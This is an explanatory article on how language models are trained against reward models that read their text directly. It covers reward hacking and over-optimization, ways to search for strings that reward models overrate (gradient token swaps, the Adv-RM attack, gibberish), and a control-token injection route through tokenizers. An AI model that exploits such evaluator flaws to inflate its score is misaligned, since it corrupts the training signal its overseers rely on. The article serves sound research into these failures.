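# Language models trained against reward models that read their text directly

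## How is a language model trained against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. People first compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one numerically, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and later ChatGPT. The field has since added other stages, such as training on mathematics problems where software can check the answer, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training.

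In RLHF, the reward model scores the exact text that the language model writes. A robot learning to stack blocks has less direct influence on its score, because its outputs must pass through motors, physics and a camera first.

### Tokens and the policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called its vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) went through the complete vocabularies of ten reward models. They counted about 128,000 tokens for the models in Meta's Llama 3 family and about 256,000 for those in Google's Gemma family. These vocabularies contain words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji, several kinds of whitespace, and control tokens that mark structure, such as where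 a message begins.

Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the draw produces a special end-of-sequence token, or when the text reaches a length limit. A complete response is therefore a sequence of tokens that ends in a stop token, and its probability is a product:

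π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(stop | x, y₁ … yₙ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π is the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ different sequences of just 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

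The policy is already trained before reinforcement learning begins. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which already predicted web text well. They fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with answers that people had written. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a policy that put most of its probability on readable English.

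### How comparisons become a score

To train their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers then removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, from their fine-tuned language model and trained the network to output a single number. In the usual design, which Lambert sets out in code, the network processes the whole prompt and response, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score r(x, y).

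No labeler ever supplies such a number. Labelers supply choices, and a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links choices to scores. It gives each item a positive strength p and puts the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

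where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A two-billion-parameter reward model from the Gemma family gave "love" 4.344 and "bliss" 3.922. The difference is 0.422, and σ(0.422) is about 0.60, so under Bradley-Terry the model predicts that people would pick "love" over "bliss" 60% of the time. If a labeler picked "love", the loss on that pair would be 0.50. If the labeler picked "bliss", the loss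 would be 0.93, and training would push the two scores toward the opposite order. The same model gave "ransomware" −9.375, which is 13.7 below "love". That gap implies odds of about 900,000 to one, which no realistic number of human comparisons could confirm.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also sets no maximum score.

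On ordinary responses, a reward model predicts people's preferences about as well as the labels allow. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labelers with 69.6%. These figures cover only the kind of response that the labelers saw. A reward model also scores fragments of code, runs of spaces and strings of random tokens, but those scores are extrapolations.

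### One step of training

At each training step, the algorithm takes a prompt from a dataset and samples several responses from the current policy. The reward model scores each response together with the prompt. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to raise the probability of the responses that scored well and lower the probability of the others. Ouyang and colleagues used a dataset of 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

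Algorithms differ in the standard they use to judge a response's score. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simple variant that Lambert describes, uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses score 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting from each the mean of the other three gives 2.67, 0, −0.67 and −2.00. The update makes the first response more likely in proportion to 2.67, leaves the second alone, and makes the last two less likely.

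The mathematics behind the update is worth a few lines, because it settles what information the policy gets from the reward model. The aim is to raise the expected score, which is a sum over every possible response of its probability times its score. No computer could add up 10⁵¹⁰ terms. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this lets the gradient of the whole sum take a more useful form:

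∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and applies only to the policy's log-probability. The reward model contributes only a number, r(x, y). The algorithm does not differentiate through the reward model, so the update does not depend on how the score would have changed if one token had been different. The update rule would be the same if the number came from a person, a test program, or another language model acting as a judge. "Evaluator" here means whatever produces the score.

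The policy learns only from responses that its current version generates, which is called on-policy sampling. If the policy never samples a string, that string has no effect on training, even if the reward model would give it a very high score. In practice, developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch, according to Lambert, so the later steps use samples from a slightly older version of the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, corrects for this by reweighting the samples, and it ignores updates that would change a response's probability too much at once.

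In most reinforcement learning, the policy's action affects the situation it faces next. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance a pole, the policy pushes the cart left or right, and the equations of motion determine where the cart and pole go next. Lambert notes that ordinary RLHF has no such step. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from the dataset, whatever the response was.

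### The penalty for moving away

Developers rarely maximize the score alone. The standard objective is:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score of responses sampled from the policy. In the second, π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the frozen one:

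KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

with the average again taken over the trained policy's own responses. Its unit, when the logarithms are natural ones, is the nat. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, that response contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the price per nat. At a β of 0.1 (an invented figure), the response would have to earn an extra 0.23 points of reward to pay for its new popularity. The charge is steepest for text that the starting policy would almost never have written.

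Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at each token to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model. In their final models they also added a term for predicting ordinary web text, because RLHF had made the model somewhat worse on standard language benchmarks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the same trade-off as maximizing the expected score while keeping the KL divergence under a limit of K nats. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, though many developers turn it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

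### When score and quality come apart

Training pushes up the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a better measure of quality, the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward would be people's considered judgment, but that is expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold model, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the gold model in such experiments is also a flawed neural network, the experiments measure how far one model departs from another.

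Over-optimization is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy may still earn a high proxy reward on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means a higher gold reward.

Reward hacking means gaining a high score through a flaw in the evaluator instead of by doing the task well. Aouad and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, as many researchers do, but it helps to separate them because a gap between proxy and gold reward can open without any exploit. Gao and colleagues give the simplest case, where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. The top-scoring responses then score well partly because of noise. If quality and noise both follow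 normal distributions with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward still rises, so a fall in it must have another cause.

One candidate is the adversarial example, which researchers first studied in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed how a small change in each pixel value would affect the error of GoogLeNet, a network that names the object in a picture. They moved every value by 0.007 in whichever direction raised the error. That amount corresponds to the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image and is far too small to see. In their famous example, which *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints, the network labels the altered copy of a panda photograph a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the large number of pixels in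 a picture, since many tiny changes that all push the network the same way add up to a large one.

For reward models, the term more broadly means any input found by search that an evaluator scores very differently from how a careful human would, even if it isn't a small alteration of another input. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) look for responses that score highly although they are poor and unlike the reward model's training data. They count an attack as successful when the reward model and the gold judgment rank two responses in opposite orders.

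The panda attack depended on two kinds of access. Goodfellow and colleagues had the network's gradients, which they used to work out what to change, and they could edit the image file directly. Someone holding a picture up to a camera could not have set each pixel. A policy in RLHF doesn't have the reward model's gradients, so it has to find high-scoring text by sampling. But it does have direct access to the input, because the reward model reads the text the policy writes.

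## Does anything stand between the model's text and the reward model's input?

A robot and a language model can both learn from an evaluator's scores, but different things happen to their outputs before the evaluator sees them. Let y be an output of the policy, and let T be the map that turns y into the evaluator's input. The score is then r(T(y)). The evaluator's input space contains everything that anyone could feed to it, whether or not it makes sense. The reachable set is the part of that space that the policy's outputs can produce:

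reachable set = { T(y) : y is a possible output of the policy }

This is the image of T. If the evaluator misjudges an input outside the image, even very badly, the error doesn't affect training, because no model output maps to that input.

When an evaluator watches a robot through a camera, y is a series of motor commands and T has at least three parts. Actuators turn the commands into forces, physics turns the forces into movements of the robot and whatever it touches, and the camera turns the scene into pixels. As an invented example, suppose the robot's arm has seven joints with 1,000 distinguishable positions each, and nothing else in the room moves. The arm can then produce at most 10²¹ different pictures. A camera with a million color pixels has more than 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, but nearly all of them look like static, and no command to the robot would produce those. This restriction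 is a realizability limit. Physics and sensors impose such limits, and image decoders and program execution can too.

For a text policy, T changes very little. *ESPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of PPO, describes text generation as a decision process in which each action only appends the chosen token to the text so far. No physical dynamics come between the chosen tokens and the resulting text. If the reward model receives the prompt and response unchanged, then T(y) = (x, y), so T acts as the identity on the response.

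*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp an object while a human evaluator watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This worked because a picture discards depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look like a hand around it. But the hand still had to move to the right place, and the evaluator saw an accurate picture of the scene. The policy could not produce a fake image of a successful grasp, or add the faint pattern of pixel changes that makes a network label a panda a gibbon. A text policy writes the reward model's input directly, so it can write "I have checked this calculation" without checking anything, or write 2,000 tokens of nonsense.

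### Every sequence has some probability

The claim that a text policy can write anything follows from how it picks tokens. Its last layer produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here s is the prompt and the text so far, z_a is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a non-zero probability at every step. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every response has a non-zero probability too. A token whose logit is 30 below the leading token's can have a probability of about one in ten trillion. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gap would have to reach roughly 90 to 100 before the probability rounded to zero.

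With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of different sequences of 2,048 tokens is:

128,000²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰

Adding all the shorter responses raises the total by less than a thousandth of one percent. The length limit of 2,048 is realistic, since *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used it in its attacks on reward models.

But a sequence with non-zero probability may never be sampled. If a policy gave every token the same probability, a particular 2,048-token sequence would come up about once in 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ attempts. Learning to write English makes most gibberish even less likely. A training run samples only a tiny part of the reachable set, which is everything the policy could write.

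### Three premises

To conclude that a policy with this much freedom must eventually exploit its reward model requires three premises, which I will call error, reachability and pressure.

Error means the reward model gives high scores to some bad inputs. Reachability means the policy can produce those inputs. Pressure means training moves the policy towards them. If T is the identity, so that the reward model reads the policy's text unchanged, only reachability follows.

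The error premise is a claim about the reward model. If a reward model judged every string as a careful person would, the policy could still write all 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ sequences but would gain nothing from the bad ones. Real reward models are imperfect, but they don't generally overrate nonsense. When Zhang and colleagues gave a leading reward model sequences of 2,048 random tokens, it scored them −3.42 on average, compared with +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. Overrated strings must therefore be rare among all possible strings, and exploiting them requires some way of finding them.

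The pressure premise is about the training method. A language model that learns by imitating human answers has the same vocabulary and softmax as one in RLHF, so it can write the same strings. But its training objective only rewards matching the demonstrations, not writing strings that would fool a reward model.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, drew a similar distinction in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay considers a main system that developers train or check with the help of another model, the helper. In RLHF, the main system is the policy and the helper is the reward model. FAR.AI rated several approaches by the main system's ability to exploit the helper, its incentive to do so, and the resulting risk:

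| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people to judge, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which copies of an imitation-trained model help to train its successor | High | Low | Medium |
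| Auditing tools that test or inspect a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective, and they summarize an argument rather than measurements. Ability covers the computing resources available for developing an exploit and the main system's knowledge of the helper, from a rough idea of the evaluation method to full access to the helper's weights. Incentive is high when the helper supplies the training signal. Reinforcement learning and imitation learning have the same ability rating, so the difference in risk between them comes entirely from incentive, which corresponds to the pressure premise. The policy doesn't need to know it has an incentive. FAR.AI notes that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process", such as the gradient descent that trains the policy.

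FAR.AI's account of ability leaves out control over the helper's input. Its row for learned reward models covers both RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, a method researchers often use with robots to infer a reward function from behavior. Even if a text policy and a robot had the same computing resources and knowledge of their evaluators, the text policy would have many more inputs to choose from.

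How much this extra freedom matters depends on where the evaluator's errors are. FAR.AI's main evidence for the error premise comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. It had to follow the rules of Go, so it could reach far fewer board positions than one could feed directly to KataGo's network. A realizability limit protects an evaluator only if it excludes the inputs that the evaluator misjudges, and in Go it evidently didn't exclude enough of them.

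### From the prompt to the score

In real training code, T is only close to the identity, because several steps can change a response before the reward model scores it. Some steps shrink the reachable set, so that no output leads to certain inputs the reward model could process. Others only relabel the set, changing which output leads to which input while the same inputs remain possible.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents a complete pipeline for training a model to summarize Reddit posts. The code puts the forum's name, the title and the post into a fixed template that ends in "TL;DR:", and pads the result on the left to 512 tokens. The policy then writes up to 53 tokens. The policy and the reward model began as copies of the same fine-tuned language model, so they share a tokenizer, and the code can pass the policy's tokens to the reward model without converting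 them to text. The input still differs slightly from the format used in the reward model's own training, where the padding came at the end. Moving the padding changed the largest model's scores by about 0.0005 on average.

The policy has no control over the first 512 tokens of the reward model's input, which are a prompt from the dataset. It therefore can't trigger a flaw that appears only after prompts outside the dataset. But the fixed prompt doesn't restrict the response, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are still about 10²⁴⁹ possible 53-token responses to each post.

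### Truncated sampling

The argument from the softmax assumes that software samples from the whole distribution, and often it doesn't. Top-K sampling considers only the K most likely tokens at each step. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting distribution as:

μ_K(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_{b in top K} exp(z_b) if a is in the top K, and 0 otherwise

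This shrinks the set of sequences the model can produce. With K = 10, there are at most 10²⁰⁴⁸ sequences of 2,048 tokens, down from 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ with the full vocabulary. Unlikely continuations, including most gibberish, now have a probability of exactly zero.

But the set of reachable strings changes during training. Li and colleagues explain that truncation affects which samples the software collects but doesn't change the policy's own softmax. Each update changes the network's parameters, which all contexts share, so it also changes the ranking of tokens that the software has never sampled. A token in eleventh place can move into the top ten, making strings that contain it reachable. Truncation therefore keeps samples close to what is currently likely under the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular string will stay unreachable.

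Li and colleagues truncated for efficiency. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems. After 150 million generated tokens, its estimated accuracy averaged 18.3% with the full vocabulary, 21.5% with K = 10 and 23.4% with K = 20. A schedule that began with K = 10 and ended with the full vocabulary reached 23.3%. The ranking is uncertain because each setting had only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.6 points. The researchers graded programs by running them, so the experiment doesn't test whether truncation protects a reward model. But it suggests that developers may truncate for reasons unrelated to reward hacking, and may stop later in the same run.

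Top-p sampling, another common method, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When p is below 1, tokens outside that set have zero probability of being sampled. This is a problem for algorithms that reweight samples, because the policy being trained still gives those tokens some probability. One remedy is to apply the same restriction during the update. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026) more simply turn truncation off, so that samples can come from the full vocabulary.

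Lowering the temperature, by contrast, makes unlikely tokens rarer but leaves the reachable set the same. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so a low value makes likely tokens likelier. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, because higher values led to incoherent text. A token with a millionth of the leading token's probability at temperature 1 has about one 370-millionth of it at 0.7.

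### Length limits

A length limit makes the set of possible responses finite, though still enormous. It also means the reward model can receive responses that stop mid-sentence. Lambert warns that frequent cut-offs give the reward model inputs unlike its training data and make its scores unpredictable. The remedy is to use the reward model's score only when the response ends in a stop token, and otherwise to give the policy a penalty.

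The Reddit pipeline follows this rule and gives unfinished summaries a constant score of −1. The stop token matters because the reward model is trained to produce a meaningful score only at that last position, although its final layer produces a number at every token. In a sample summary from the paper, the numbers range from −7.04 to 0.24 for the words shown, and the number at the stop token is 0.65. The rule therefore removes unfinished responses from the reachable set but keeps any text that leaves room for a stop token.

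Limiting the length of the reward model's training examples does not change T. Guo and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens but set no explicit limit on the length of the text it could score. The policy may therefore be able to produce text longer than any the reward model was trained on.

### Decoding and re-tokenizing

If the policy and the reward model come from different model families, their tokenizers number tokens differently, so the code has to decode the response into text and encode it again with the reward model's tokenizer. This can change how the text is split into tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives an example from the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, where "The", "T" and "he" are all tokens. A policy can write "The" by sampling either the single token or "T"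 followed by "he", and re-encoding turns both outputs into the single token.

Re-encoding leaves the policy able to produce every string it could before, but it reduces the set of token sequences that can reach the reward model. For example, the reward model never receives "The" split into "T" and "he". This might occasionally matter. Dong and Qin cite an experiment in which a language model refused an unsafe request in its normal tokenization but answered when the same text was split up in an unusual way. If reward models have similar weaknesses, re-encoding keeps the policy from triggering them.

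The tokens a policy samples and the tokens produced by re-encoding its text are nearly always the same. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. In the worst setting 5.2% of responses changed, and the changes affected at most 0.08% of tokens in any setting. In 201 of 274 stretches that differed, the encoder merged pieces that the policy had sampled separately, such as "T" and "he". These figures come from mathematics problems and describe the text that a training program would receive, but a reward model's encoder performs the same operation.

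Dong and Qin excluded two kinds of response in which more than the tokenization differed. The first kind stopped partway through a character. An emoji, for instance, takes up several bytes and sometimes several tokens, and half an emoji has no proper text form, so decoding can't preserve it. That removes a few fragments from the reachable set. The second kind involved special tokens, which deserve more attention.

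### Special tokens and chat templates

A policy can spell out the name of a control token, such as the one that opens a user's turn, in ordinary characters. If the reward model's encoder is set to recognize control tokens in text, it converts those characters into the control token itself. The reward model then receives a turn boundary in the middle of the response, and what follows may look like a new user message. Programmers call this kind of problem code injection.

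Whether this step shrinks the set of inputs the policy can reach depends on the settings. Some code deletes control tokens when it decodes a response and treats their spelled-out names as plain text, so the reward model never receives a control token inside the response. Code that passes the policy's tokens directly to the reward model leaves control tokens in. If the encoder converts spelled-out names into control tokens, the policy can still produce such inputs by writing the names, even if decoding deleted the control tokens it sampled. One of the high-scoring gibberish responses that Zhang and colleagues found repeats the written name of a reserved control token many times.

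The chat template arranges the prompt and response in the layout that the reward model expects. It mostly just adds the same markers around every response, so each response still leads to its own input. But template code sometimes also edits the text, for instance by trimming spaces at the ends of a message. Dong and Qin constructed six cases in which code applied a template to a conversation again, and the text stayed the same in only two. They also tried nine cases in which code rewrote a tool call, a structured request that a model sends to another program, and the text changed in all nine. When code rewrites several spellings into one standard form, the reward model never receives the other spellings. This slightly shrinks the set of reachable inputs, mostly in punctuation and spacing. Dong and Qin chose the cases themselves, so the counts don't measure how often templates alter text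 in ordinary training.

### Removing the reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before their answer, so developers have to decide which parts to give the reward model. Guo and colleagues used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning and the summary together.

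Removing the reasoning makes T many-to-one, since many chains of reasoning can precede the same summary and all receive the same helpfulness score. The policy can still present any summary to the reward model, so this step doesn't protect the reward model. It does remove the direct pressure on the reasoning to raise the helpfulness score.

Some designs fall in between. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards that cover the full reasoning, a summary of it, or only the final answer. Checking every claim in the full reasoning was expensive and gave inconsistent results, possibly because the evaluator treated tentative or self-corrected steps as final claims. The later experiments used the summary. If a separate model writes such a summary, T contains a neural network, and the evaluator receives only text that this network can be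 led to write. That could be a real restriction, a little like the one a decoder places on an image generator.

Removing the reasoning also depends on code that can fail. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some of these episodes, the reward code included preference models (another name for reward models), which therefore had access to reasoning that the developers had meant to keep out. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

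### Filters

Developers can also check responses with simple rules. Guo and colleagues added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. A response whose reasoning mixes languages can lose up to one point. A reward term like this changes which responses training favors, but doesn't restrict which text can reach the reward model.

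A hard filter gives a failing response a fixed low score, regardless of the score the reward model would have given it, so it shrinks the reachable set. The −1 for unfinished summaries is one such filter. Li and colleagues used another in their programming tasks. Their code extracts only the last marked block of program text from each response and gives zero to any response without one.

The number of strings that a filter rejects is a poor measure of its value. A filter that let through only one sequence in a million would still leave about 10¹⁰⁴⁵⁴ sequences of 2,048 tokens. A filter that rejected far fewer could be more useful if it caught the strings that the reward model scores too highly. The policy learns from the final score, so the filter and the reward model act as a single evaluator during training. The policy can still learn to produce any string that passes the filter and gets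 too high a score from the reward model.

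## What does a deliberate search of the reward model's inputs find?

Reward models give random strings low scores, so finding the bad inputs they overrate takes a deliberate search. Researchers have tried three kinds of search, which differ in how closely the inputs resemble ordinary writing. They have scored every possible one-token answer to a question, trained a policy to write high-scoring answers that are bad but mostly readable, and trained another to produce high-scoring gibberish.

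### Every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues tested nine reward models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and added the best model with two billion parameters. The largest of the ten had 27 billion. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, so the search could not miss an overrated one-token answer. This quickly becomes impractical for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion two-token answers.

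Most of the top-scoring answers were sensible. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity". Oddly, it scored "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, above "bliss". It also scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although the question asks for a thing. A three-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and ".life", written with a leading dot as in program code, sixth, well ahead of "love".

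An eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model made more obvious mistakes. It gave its second-highest score, behind "LOVE", to the control token that marks the end of a text. Its top twenty also included the programming names ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException". So reward models can overrate even the shortest possible responses, though in most of the ten models ordinary words filled nearly all of the top places.

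Some tokens scored well regardless of the question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, "sonder" again scored well, as did "depends" and "impossible". A policy that learned to give such answers could get a decent score without taking the user's question into account.

Several of the models also made the opposite error, giving very low scores to words for minority groups, including gay and Black people. The researchers compared the models' rankings with human ones from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of subjects from Wikipedia. Its users ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of safety training data. A policy can't exploit an underrated input, but training will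 steer the policy away from it.

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. For the small Gemma model, the mean was −5.28 and the standard deviation 1.40, which puts "LOVE" about seven standard deviations above the mean. If the scores had followed a normal distribution, the highest of that many tokens would have been between four and five standard deviations above the mean. Training pushes a policy towards these few high scores, so errors in them do the most damage.

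### Longer strings

For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a method that other researchers had developed for finding prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from some string and repeatedly swaps single tokens, using the reward model's gradients to guess which swaps will help, so it needs access to the model's internals. It is not guaranteed to find the best string.

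The researchers ran the search on the small Gemma model. The best single token had scored about 4.6, but "** LIFE." scored 9.4. The asterisks mark bold type in Markdown, a common formatting language, so a little formatting and a full stop roughly doubled the score.

When the question no longer asked for a one-word answer, many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. One that scored 9.7 ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A high-scoring answer about the worst thing ever ended with "This famous response WINS!" Emoji and remarks that the question is subjective were also common in the best strings. Warmth, emphasis and a refusal to commit may have raised these scores. The results don't include scores for well-written answers to the same questions, so they don't show that ungrammatical answers scored higher than grammatical ones would have. Christian and colleagues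 also note that it is unclear how such preferences interact with the KL penalty in real training.

### How far reward models disagree

The ten models had similar purposes and scored well on leaderboards, yet they often ranked the same answers differently. Christian and colleagues measured this on the EloEverything items with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two reward models, τ averaged 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs. Between a reward model and the website's users, it averaged 0.29, which means agreement on about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. The website's users are a self-selected group who also see pictures of the items, so their ranking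 is a rough standard, but that doesn't explain why the models disagree with each other.

Part of a reward model's bias comes from its base model, the language model that developers turned into the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, attribute over a quarter of the variance in token-rank differences to the choice of base model. Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. To rule out other causes, the researchers trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and in two models from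 another group it was still large after more than 630,000.

A reward model's scores for unusual text depend partly on incidental choices, such as which base model it was built from. Two reward models can give similar scores to ordinary answers but very different scores to a strange one, and an attacker can use this difference.

### Responses that one reward model accepts and another rejects

Every policy trained against a reward model searches for high-scoring text, but much of what it finds is good. An attacker wants text that scores highly and is bad, so the search needs some sign of badness, and asking people at every step would be too expensive. Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that maximizes:

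r_target(x, y) − λ × r_second(x, y)

The policy earns this reward only if the target model scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The weight λ is typically greater than 1, so a very low score from the second model counts for more than a very high score from the target. When the researchers dropped the condition on the target's score, the attack never succeeded, presumably because the policy could then earn its reward with text that both models scored low.

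Disagreement between reward models helps identify bad responses only when the text is unusual. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement correlated with a simulated gold reward. The correlation was −0.70 on the unusual responses that Adv-RM found, but only −0.05 on ordinary responses.

The researchers' first test of the attack also used a simulated gold reward, from a model with 70 billion parameters. The target and the second model each had eight billion parameters and differed only in the order of their training data. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeded if the target and the gold model gave opposite rankings. The researchers also used a strict criterion, which required the target to score the response above average while the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations below average.

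For comparison, the researchers over-trained an ordinary policy against the same target, for three times as many steps as had given the best results. Its responses met the standard criterion 8.31% of the time and the strict one 2.85%, compared with 99.31% and 92.91% for Adv-RM. On a separate test set, the over-trained policy did slightly worse and Adv-RM reached 100% on both measures.

The over-trained policy had quirks, such as excessive formatting, but its answers were often no worse than those of the policy it started from. It could write every string that Adv-RM's policy could, and the same reward model scored it. The results differed mainly because the two policies were trained for different objectives. Adv-RM also got some help from filtering, since the researchers generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the greatest disagreement. Even without filtering, its strict success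 rate was 73%.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. Four people, who did not know which method had produced which response, judged 50 samples for each method. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also acted as judges. The table gives the share of attacks in which the judge disagreed with the target:

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-trained policy, human judges |
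|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

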